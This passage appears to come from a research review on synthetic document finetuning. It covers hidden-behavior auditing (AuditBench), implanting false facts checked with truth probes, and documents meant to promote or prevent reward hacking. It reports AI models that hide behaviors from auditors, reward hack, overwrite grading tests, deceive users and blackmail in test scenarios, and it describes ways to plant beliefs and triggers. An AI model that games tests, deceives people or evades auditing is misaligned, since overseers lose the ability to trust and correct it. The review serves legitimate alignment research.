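In the replication, every model trained on demonstrations had already been trained on the documents. Comparing the two sources directly requires teaching the same behavior to separate models, one from each source. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 behaviors in *AuditBench*, again using Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviors include flattering users, opposing AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

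For each behavior, some models trained on 40,000 documents describing evaluations in which researchers had observed the behavior in a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Other models trained on 6,000 conversations, of which half demonstrated the behavior and half were ordinary chats. During testing, every model received a short instruction that identified it as PRISM-4 but didn't mention the behavior.

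The documents were enough to produce the behavior when the prompt named PRISM-4. As with Pangolin, the documents describe the character the model is playing. Reports of evaluations may also quote some of PRISM-4's replies, and those quotations would be demonstrations.

All the finished models showed their behavior more strongly than untrained Llama, whichever kind of data they were first trained on. But every model had also gone through a later stage of training that included 1,000 demonstrations, so comparing the finished models can't show whether documents alone produce the behavior as strongly as demonstrations alone.

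The clearest difference was in recall. In a post accompanying the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before that further stage, the document-trained models stated their hidden behavior in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for the demonstration-trained models. A document-trained model can answer by repeating what the documents say about PRISM-4, while a demonstration-trained model has to describe a habit that its training data only demonstrated. It sometimes succeeds, but the low rate shows that a model can act in a certain way without readily being able to describe the behavior.

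To measure how easily an outsider could discover the behaviors, the team built an automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the auditor made 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. A correct guess only had to name the behavior, not explain how training had produced it.

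Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had trained on demonstrations. The two groups also differed in their later training, so the gap is not due to the type of data alone. The table compares models that had the same, milder form of later training, except in the first row, which shows results from before that training.

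| Measure | Documents | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its behavior | about 51% | about 9% |
| Auditor succeeds using chat alone | 40.2% | about 34% |
| Auditor succeeds with a tool that reads or changes activations (average of five) | 46.9% | about 34% |

With chat alone, the document-trained models were only slightly easier to audit than the demonstration-trained ones. The largest gain came from a tool that dropped the chat format and had the model continue many different openings of plain text. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models, but its success rate on the demonstration-trained models improved much less. Continuing plain text closely matches how the document-trained models were trained, so they may just have written more text like their documents. In that case, the auditor was mostly finding evidence of what the model had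 stored, which may not be what drives its replies to users.

SAEs gave the auditor little help overall, but they helped a lot with the document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. The auditor identified this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE's features. These features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and were active on a fixed set of general questions about the model. As with Haiku's RM-bias features, the subject of the documents appeared in the activations even when the user had not raised it. The features did not show which side the model took, so the auditor still had to ask it about policy.

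Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the ease of auditing to the descriptions themselves, but there were also many more documents than conversations. In addition, half of the conversations were ordinary chats, while the documents apparently had no ordinary text mixed in. Such text would have reduced the constant change in activations that reveals the documents' subject. Auditing a model trained on an equal mixture of PRISM-4 documents and ordinary web pages would show whether descriptions are easier to detect than demonstrations, or whether the auditor was detecting undiluted training data.

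## False facts taught by documents, and how the model represents them

The Llama model that cited the fictional Oxford study might have been treating it as real, or just repeating its training documents. Two projects tried to distinguish these possibilities by teaching models false claims about the world, such as the 450°F cakes and the cubic law of gravity. Wang and colleagues published their work in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues followed in October with harder tests. Unlike most descriptions of an invented assistant, many of these claims contradict something the model learned in pretraining, which could lead it to reject them.

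### From plausible claims to absurd ones

Both groups sorted claims by how strongly they conflict with what the model had already learned. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims of four kinds in Llama 3.3 70B, training a separate model for each claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
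| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents per claim. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically appears after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and that the egregious claims benefit from more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. For the claim that reviewers skip code below an "ignore" comment, training repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of on 40,000 different ones cut the rate of belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

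A claim's plausibility mattered far more than the credibility of the sources named in the documents. Before training, the team gave Llama questions with one true and one false option and recorded how much probability it assigned to the false one. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the later tests. Llama's own plausibility ratings predicted the results less well.

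### Using the claim in other tasks

The smart oven and the bakery budget come from tests that Slocum and colleagues designed to measure generality, meaning whether the model uses a claim when nobody has mentioned it. The tests included practical tasks, questions about the claim's consequences, and rough numerical estimates. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the team dropped ambiguous responses.

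The researchers compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with prompting and with direct editing of the model's weights. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which treats a weight matrix as a lookup table. It finds the activations that represent a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, and changes the weights so that those activations lead to "450°F" instead of "350°F".

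Prompting and SDF both produced models that used the claims widely, though they used egregious claims less. The cubic law of gravity even changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest, and making more edits brought no consistent improvement. It is suited to short associations, such as a country and its capital, so the researchers had to break several paragraphs of background into separate one-sentence edits. The result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a whole story, but it might have worked better for a single short fact.

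The variety of the documents affected how well models used a claim much more than how well they recalled it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, all the documents were paraphrases of the same background text. Models trained on this set answered direct questions about the claim as well as the others did, but were much worse at using it in related tasks. Wang and colleagues had found paraphrases about as good as documents, but their comparison used the side-by-side test, which asks about the claim directly. In the chatbot experiments, too, models could recite a description long before they reliably followed it.

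### Keeping the claim under challenge

A model that uses a claim from its prompt may just be following instructions. Challenging the model is a better test of whether it endorses the claim, and prompting and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) produced different results on this test.

In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely affected the SDF models but substantially lowered belief in the prompted ones. In another test, Claude spent four turns arguing against the claim and pointing out contradictions. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the SDF models mostly kept defending it, and some tried to persuade Claude with supporting details from their training documents. Egregious claims were again the exception, especially when the researchers asked the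 model to find the errors in a passage that contained the claim.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case, it noted that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question what they firmly believe, so a model trained to question its beliefs might behave differently.

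Evidence in the prompt was more effective. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the SDF models often accepted it. But when the search returned the false account, Llama without SDF training accepted it about as readily, even though it had learned the truth in pretraining. The test therefore shows how much weight models give to search results, not that the implanted claims were unusually weak.

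The best behavioral evidence that SDF models are not just role-playing comes from a comparison with a model told to pretend that a claim was true. The two did similarly on ordinary questions. In test situations where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model largely stopped giving the subtle falsehoods and the false versions of earlier events, while the SDF model kept giving them. Wang and colleagues also finetuned their models on mathematical reasoning, which was unrelated to the false claims, and found no loss of belief.

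### How a truth probe reads an implanted claim

A truth probe provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. Slocum and colleagues trained one in the following steps.

1. They made 200 true and false question-and-answer items from an encyclopedic dataset, none of them about the implanted claim.
2. They ran the edited model on each item and recorded its activations $h$ at the last token, in layer 35 of 80.
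3. They fitted a logistic regression, which finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is high for the true items and low for the false ones. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.
4. They checked that the probe also worked on other sets of simple statements.
5. They took a question about the implanted claim, attached the false answer to make one statement and the true answer to make another, and applied the probe to both.

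Suppose $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 for the statement that cakes bake at 450°F and −0.8 for the statement that they bake at 350°F. The probe then gives the first an 82% chance of being true and the second 31%. The researchers counted a false claim as believed only when, as here, the probe rated the false statement as true and the true one as false. Random guessing would produce this result a quarter of the time.

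SDF passed this test for most claims, though not for the most egregious ones. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a simpler probe in both Haiku and Llama. The probe also classified the original facts as false, so the documents had done more than add a second acceptable answer.

The effect can also spread to related facts. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track related beliefs and unrelated control beliefs after document training. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but so did some of the controls. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the controls were more stable, but the change did not always spread to related beliefs. If probe readings also shift for unrelated statements, some of the shift for the implanted claim may be unrelated to its content.

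### What a "true" reading establishes

Claims given in a prompt passed the same probe test about as well as claims taught by SDF, but prompted models stopped asserting them under pressure. A "true" reading from the probe therefore doesn't show whether a model will keep asserting a claim when challenged, or whether it would still treat the claim as true in another conversation.

There are at least two ways to interpret this. The probe might pick up something weaker than belief, such as whether a statement fits what the model has been told. Or the prompt might change what the model believes, but only while the prompt is there. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that prompts sometimes do appear to alter a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts its usual answer may not be lying. They add that using finetuned test models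 doesn't solve this, because researchers still have to work out what those models believe. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* goes further, describing models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp, checkable beliefs. On that view, a claim can pass the probe and fail in a debate without contradiction.

Researchers could also test whether the direction the probe found affects behavior, by shifting the cake model's activations along it toward "false" while the model writes the oven code. If the code went back to 350°F, the model's use of the claim would depend on that direction.

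An ordinary truth probe could also miss a sign of disbelief that is specific to implanted claims, because it is not trained on any. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a stricter, "adversarial" probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each. Without the implanted true claims, the probe could succeed just by recognizing whatever came from synthetic documents. They reason that if such a probe can identify a false claim, the model may "know" that the claim is false even though its answers don't show it.

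The probe caught the subtle and egregious falsehoods. It missed all the events dated after the training data ends and three of the five earlier ones. When the researchers left out the implanted true claims, it caught more of the earlier events, presumably because it could then use the marks of synthetic text.

The results for later events are weak evidence because the model had no information that contradicted these claims, so even an ideal probe could not have detected that they were false. The earlier events are a better test, since the model's training data probably included true reports about them, but there were only five. Even where the probe missed a false claim, the activations may still contain a difference that a linear probe on one layer, trained on 59 other subjects, didn't find.

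If the adversarial probe detects a false claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The probe relied partly on how normal a statement seems and partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. The model may represent the less plausible claims somewhat like suppositions, which would fit how it uses the cubic law in a physics problem and rejects it when asked whether it is true. But those features could also reflect the style of the documents.

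### Traces in unrelated text

Truth probes look for a reaction to the claim itself, whereas the average differences in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* come from unrelated text. With $h'$ for the finetuned model's activations in a middle layer and $h$ for the original model's, the average difference at token position $j$ is

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h'_{i,j} - h_{i,j}\right),$$

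where $N$ is the number of texts. The researchers computed this for each of the first five positions. Most of what the texts contain cancels out in this average, leaving whatever finetuning adds every time.

The researchers used a method called Patchscope to turn the difference into words. They gave the model a prompt that had it repeat a series of words, and inserted the difference in place of the next word. The model then produced the words that the difference most resembled. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning data, depending on the model. Steering with the difference also produced text related to that data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model that had been trained on false baking advice began a text about a method for baking cakes.

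To check that they weren't reading too much into these outputs, the researchers gave them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which did not know how the models had been trained. After asking the models five questions, it identified at least the broad subject of training for 91% of the 33 models. An investigator that could only converse with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first investigator did worse on the details, earning one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

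The traces probably come from the narrowness of the training data. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favoring cake-related words from the first token, whatever the text. This would explain why removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their training documents. Removing differences between random pairs of activations had almost no effect. Removing the original difference made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if they had overfitted. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but no more so than with random differences.

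### Mechanism or by-product

If the constant difference carried the false belief, weakening the difference should weaken the belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* added between 4,000 and 80,000 web pages to a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Even 4,000 pages made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 pages, the investigator could on average identify only the broad subject. Two of the three small models kept most of their belief in the false facts. The third, Llama 3.2 1B, lost its traces with the first 4,000 pages and became noticeably less likely to accept the facts.

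The main experiments by Slocum and colleagues agree with the results from the two models that kept their beliefs. Half of the training documents were ordinary web pages, yet the models still used and defended the claims. The steps that reduced stray mentions of the claims had little effect on belief. Under the test proposed for the constant-vector account, these results suggest that the constant difference is mostly a by-product that makes the model bring up the documents' subject too readily, and that something else stores the claim.

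Another of their results supports this. They told models that they had recently learned some false information and asked what it was, then did the same for true information. Models trained only on synthetic documents named the implanted claim at about the same rate in both cases. These models could report which subject had become prominent, but not whether they had learned something false about it.

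This evidence doesn't rule out a vector that appears only at relevant words. Training might add a vector at the word "cake" that points toward 450°F, and an average over unrelated texts would not show it. The results for Llama 3.2 1B are also ambiguous, since a small model might depend more on the constant difference or might learn less from documents mixed with other text. Removing the difference from the cake model and then asking it for a baking temperature would be more informative than measuring how well it predicts documents.

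These traces are a reason to be cautious about studying document training through test models trained on narrow data. The same study found that broad training for chat left minimal traces or none. Yet the investigator could still identify the subject of the synthetic documents when the researchers compared finetuned chat models with base models, a difference that includes all of post-training. A description mixed into a commercial model's training data would probably leave a much fainter trace, even if the model came to treat it as true.

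### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for each set of claims. In 2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to do this training only once. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts, with up to about 500 documents per fact. Before each document they placed its fact in a special tag, which they excluded from the loss. They then put a new false fact in the tag and questioned the model as usual. For comparison, they trained 25 SDF models, each on a single fact.

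An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. In separate runs, a model trained on 100 facts reached 65%, and one trained on 10,000 reached 86%. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the main model came close to SDF for most kinds of fact. It did worse on events after its training data ended, which it often attributed to the prompt because it had no other source for them.

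To test how the model responded to pushback, the researchers first asked it whether the false statement was accurate. They then replied that the statement contradicted reliable sources, and finally that they had checked authoritative references and the model should correct itself. The prompt-trained model kept asserting the false statement more often than the original model but less often than the SDF models. The score is the share of all attempted conversations in which the model asserted the fact at the start and kept asserting it, so some of the gap may come from conversations in which the model never accepted the fact.

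The study does not establish why these beliefs give way more easily, but the likely reasons are that the prompt-trained model had access to the source of the fact and sometimes treated the fact as an instruction, using phrases such as "the provided facts state that". A user's objection can override an instruction without requiring the model to revise anything it learned. After reinforcement learning that penalized such phrases, the model resisted pushback better, though still not as well as the SDF models. The penalty may have taught it to stop mentioning the source without strengthening the belief.

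An SDF model also has more material to use in an argument. It was trained on thousands of documents full of invented experts and supporting evidence, and the models that debated Claude used such details. The prompt-trained model has only the short statement in its tag and must generate any further support itself.

What the model learned in pretraining probably matters too. SDF trains the weights toward one false fact, and the standard probe suggests that this makes the true version look false. The prompt-trained model never trained on the new fact, and the researchers chose a learning rate at which it did not believe false facts without the tag. The true version is presumably still intact in its weights, and an objection from the user may be enough to make the model return to it.

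If so, the activations might show signs of disbelief. The researchers checked with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an intermediate layer's activations are pushing the final output toward. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" registered while the model was answering. In the original model, a false fact in the tag produced a strong reading. In the prompt-trained model, the reading was about as low as in an SDF model answering about its own implanted fact. Like the truth probe, the lens was applied before any challenge and did not show which model would back down. Repeating the measurement after each objection would show whether the model comes to represent the fact as false or backs down while still representing it as true.

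The SDF models may also have resisted pushback partly because training made them worse at recognizing fiction in general. The researchers asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, including some the researchers had invented. The prompt-trained model kept most of the original model's ability to tell the difference, while the SDF models lost it. This loss could make a model defend a false fact more firmly without believing that fact more deeply. The prompt-trained model's data had included true facts and ordinary chats, so adding the same material to the SDF models' data and repeating the pushback test would show how much of their resistance remains.

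## Documents about reward hacking, before and after further training

The false facts about cakes and gravity persisted through some unrelated training in mathematics. A commercial model goes through far more training, much of it aimed at how the model behaves. In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported what happens when the documents describe the model's own behavior and post-training then targets that behavior directly.

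### Two corpora with opposite claims

One set of documents describes a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it has the chance, and the other a world in which it never does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets around four parallel facts, for example that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit in the first set and completely secure in the second. The pro-hacking set adds three facts linking thinking about reward to hacking, and it is larger, at 149.9 million tokens compared with 92.3 million. Terms related to reward hacking are about equally common in both, so if vocabulary alone affected behavior, both sets should push a model in the same direction.

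The researchers trained several base models on each set for three passes. They then gave the models tasks that encouraged reward hacking, such as writing a persuasive phone review. A classifier checked whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. The prompt included a few sample conversations without reward hacking and a statement that the model could reason in a scratchpad hidden from oversight.

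| Measure | No documents | "Claude hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Hacking moved in the direction of the claim in both models, so the content of the documents mattered as well as their subject. But the effect was small compared with the claim, since the largest model hacked in only about one reply in eleven after training on text stating that Claude *always* hacks. The hacking rate after training on anti-hacking documents could hardly have reached zero, because some of the criteria, such as pretentious language, also fit replies that involve no hacking.

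Reasoning about reward increased with both sets, though much less with the anti-hacking one. Hu and colleagues attribute the anti-hacking set's increase to documents stating that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. Such documents mention reward while describing good behavior. With this set, the largest model reasoned about reward more often and hacked less.

Two other models did not fit the pattern. One of the larger ones did not hack more after training on the pro-hacking documents, and the researchers could not identify why. The smallest did not hack less after training on the anti-hacking documents, perhaps because 10–15% of its replies were off task anyway. The difference in corpus size probably matters little, since most of the change in hacking came within the first 59 million tokens.

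The team then gave Haiku a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its replies. After the pro-hacking documents, Haiku was more deceptive and more likely to match its political answers to the user's stated views. The matching increased even when Haiku had to answer without a scratchpad, so the documents don't work only by leading the model to write about reward and then act on what it wrote. Haiku also tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

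### What post-training leaves

Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects. Hu and colleagues continued training the Haiku models either on supervised conversations or with reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or nearly zero under every scheme. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one variant of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1% to 1.5%.

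Milder effects sometimes remained. Models trained on the pro-hacking documents hacked slightly more after every kind of further training, although some of these differences may be noise. The anti-hacking documents still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised training removes more of the effect because it trains the model on replies from an outside source, whereas reinforcement learning works with replies the model already produces. They applied each method separately, and a commercial pipeline that uses both would probably leave less of the effect.

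A description can also affect what a model learns later, even after its visible effects have gone. In a side experiment, all the models reasoned little about reward after supervised training for helpfulness. After further reinforcement learning that accepted hacks, the models that had trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more than the others.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found more persistent effects with a much larger intervention. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The model trained without these documents chose the harmful option in 45% of test questions, compared with 9% for the model whose documents showed AI systems choosing well and 51% for the model whose documents showed them choosing badly. After supervised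 finetuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on good choices still chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without synthetic documents.

These documents include fiction that shows an AI system acting and explains its reasons, so they mix demonstration with description. They also match the test closely, since the team generated thousands of documents for each question in the main set. This match does not fully explain the drop in harmful choices, because they also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had generated no documents. The bad choices in the documents had no effect on the results for those questions.

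In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested documents from the same collection on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. It trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well, another on 230,000 about systems choosing badly, and a third on neither. Each set had about 340 million tokens. All three versions then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

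On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models kept the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. On most chat tests, the models trained on the two kinds of document had similar scores, and both matched or beat the model trained without documents. All three had similar averages on tests of the models as agents, which included coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

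OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model. If so, what the documents claim matters in situations similar to those they describe, while in less similar situations only their topic has an effect. This is compatible with the results from Hu and colleagues, who mostly tested the behavior their documents discussed. But the base model went through the same reinforcement learning without safety training, and its alignment improved on most chat tests during that training, so the reasoning training may have mattered more than any document.

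*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that later supervised training on harmless data could erase a trained behavior, but the behavior survived better after midtraining than after alignment examples alone.

### Approving of hacking, then learning to do it

Models that learn to reward hack on coding problems can also start deceiving users or helping malicious ones. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow lesson to broad misconduct. They can often prevent it with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training system prompt that hacking is acceptable in this case. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training a model on documents with the same message beforehand could also work, so that a developer would not have to control the later training.

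The researchers generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) describing a world where developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws they can fix. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model could pass the tests by ending the program before they ran or by hard-coding the expected answers, and the system prompt described both tricks.

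Before the reinforcement learning, the model appeared to have accepted the documents' message. It spoke favorably of reward hacking, rated examples of hacking more highly than the original Llama did, and kept its position when another model argued with it. However, the tests in which another model argued back reused 40 questions that were partly about the invented world, such as whether major AI companies run programs to find flaws in their specifications. A model could defend those facts without having changed its view of hacking, so the direct questions about hacking are better evidence that it approved.

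After learning to hack, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than those trained without them. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the p-value of 0.008 is the smallest this comparison could give.

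Part of that gap existed before the model learned to hack. In the blackmail scenario, a new monitoring system is about to expose any misaligned model. Training on the documents alone raised the rate of misconduct in this scenario from almost zero to about 90%, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten measures. The researchers are not sure why the rate rose, and they note that critics have called this type of scenario unrealistic. Without the blackmail scenario, the scores are as follows.

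| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large with the documents. Reinforcement learning on repaired problems that could not be hacked brought the document-trained model only to 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to hack rather than from further training in general.

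The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner, which raises the possibility that it simply had more practice. The training method makes this unlikely. It has the model attempt each problem several times and scores attempt $i$ by its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $s$ the spread of rewards within the group. When every attempt succeeds by hacking, each reward equals the average, the advantages are zero, and the weights stop changing. Hacking approached 100% in both groups of runs, and misalignment in the document-trained model stayed level afterwards.

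Inoculation prompting worked well on the original Llama. It also helped the document-trained model, though one of the two prompts was unreliable on that model. The same general message prevented the spread of misconduct when it appeared in the prompt but not when it came from documents.

### Adding a link and breaking one

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between reward hacking and misconduct that had already formed in pretraining. To test whether documents could add a new link instead, they wrote about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) stating that AI systems that hack also favor consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Llama did not already link the two strongly, since learning to hack did not by itself change how often it gave consequentialist answers. It gave them much more often after it was trained on the documents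 and then learned to hack, but not after training on the documents alone.

A much smaller corpus can link two traits, so that training a model to show one also brings out the other. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 9 and 20 billion weights, on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed neither trait. The researchers then trained them to explain science in Ducky's style, and the models began advising users to let friendships lapse. Across three characters and both models, the trait that the later training did not target appeared in 23–93% of replies. The same later training did not produce that trait in models that had not been trained on the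 documents.

The link was also specific. When the researchers trained the smaller model on a similar but different trait, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the character's other trait appeared in at most 10% of replies. For one character, who likes owls and acacia trees, the instructions for writing the documents included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The instructions for the quantum character, who wants to conquer humanity, had no such rule, so the model seems to have learned a specific link without one.

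A model can even combine associations from separate documents. Hahm and colleagues added a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, but no document mentioned both whisky and the duck style. Training in the duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of replies. The corresponding figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

Li and colleagues (2026) aim to use this effect deliberately in model spec midtraining, in which a model trains on documents about its intended behavior before it trains on examples of that behavior. In one experiment, the documents connect a liking for cream cheese with either affordability or pro-American values. The later examples show only the liking for cream cheese, and the researchers test whether the model also adopts the value described in its documents.

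Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this with six models and pointed out that a simple increase in the value is not enough. Documents that praise America may make a model more pro-American whatever it trains on next. If $T_{de}$ is the strength of the trait, with $d = 1$ for a model trained on the documents and $e = 1$ for one trained on the examples, the evidence for a link is the interaction

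$$I = T_{11} - T_{01} - T_{10} + T_{00}.$$

The interaction is the effect of the examples after the documents minus their effect without the documents. Baines and colleagues tested six models and two values. The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one, and not significant in five, so documents can strengthen the effect of the examples, but not reliably. The largest interactions were 0.20 for affordability in one model and 0.16 for pro-American values in another, and neither model showed a significant interaction for the other value.

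For the hacking documents, with the blackmail scenario left out, the same calculation gives an interaction of $0.432 - 0.298 - 0.298 + 0.265 = 0.101$. The positive value means that the documents made hacking spread further into other misconduct. If they had only been too weak to override the old link, the interaction would have been about zero, and the model would have ended up no worse than Llama without them, so a failure to override cannot be the full explanation.

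Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, which they were supposed to weaken. This is plausible, because a text that presents hacking as a former threat has to mention the two together. Their sample article begins with an AI system that circles endlessly in a boat race to collect points, then describes how researchers stopped seeing such behavior as a danger. A model that mainly learns which ideas occur together would learn from this article to associate hacking with misalignment.

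The documents' message also differs from what the reinforcement learning rewarded. In the sample article, good AI systems find loopholes "*and tell us about them*", while silent exploitation remains a problem. During the coding problems, the model exploited loopholes for reward and nothing in the training required it to report them, which is bad behavior by the article's standard. One of the inoculation prompts states more directly that hacking in this training run is helpful and aligned. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

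The two sets of documents differ in more than the age of the link. The consequentialism documents are meant to create a link between hacking and another trait, whereas the other set is meant to break one. Even a recent link might be hard to break if training on documents is poor at conveying that two things are unrelated. A direct test would be to create the link between hacking and consequentialism with one set of documents, then train on an equally large set that denies it. If learning to hack still made the model consequentialist, the strength of pretraining would not be needed to explain the failure.

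O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, avoided the problem of overriding by inventing a token with no earlier meaning. They trained a model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave only in contexts marked by the token, and on an equal amount of ordinary text. They then trained it to give dangerous advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave harmful replies to 21% of requests for advice, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. On tests of broader misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%.

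This supports the view that a new link is easier to teach, but the documents were mostly transcripts of AI systems misbehaving, with commentary, so they contained demonstrations as well as descriptions. Documents in which the token made a model talk about baking also reduced misconduct, though by less, so part of the benefit may come from having any separate context. The separation was also imperfect, because a prompt that put the model in "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, without the token, raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to 51%.

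Corpus size alone does not explain why the hacking documents failed. Their 200 million tokens are tiny compared with pretraining, and Jose and Stastny consider scale the main limitation of their study. But the documents on consequentialism worked with less than a third as many tokens, so size matters at most in combination with the strength of the existing link. More text does not always help. When O'Brien and colleagues increased their corpus from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens, harmful advice rose from 26% to 38% (the 26% comes from a fresh version of the smaller corpus). They suspect that, with so many examples, the model learned the misbehavior better than the condition attached to it.

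Jose and Stastny also tested only one model in one coding environment, and they trained it with LoRA instead of full finetuning. The choice of model could matter a great deal. O'Brien and colleagues' method had no consistent benefit in a related model with 30 billion weights and mixed effects in one with 550 billion.

Khursheed and colleagues (2026) got another negative result in a different setting, when they tried to prevent the misalignment that comes from training a model to be helpful without regard to safety. According to Jose and Stastny, chats based on a written constitution worked no better with synthetic documents added, and the models trained with the documents misbehaved more under particular prompts.

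### When later examples disagree

Baines and colleagues had models assign crews to trading ships, a task in which later training could either agree with the documents or contradict them. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter based on fairness, and others on documents about dispatchers who seek the highest profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest charter model, with 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model of the same size chose profit 92% of the time.

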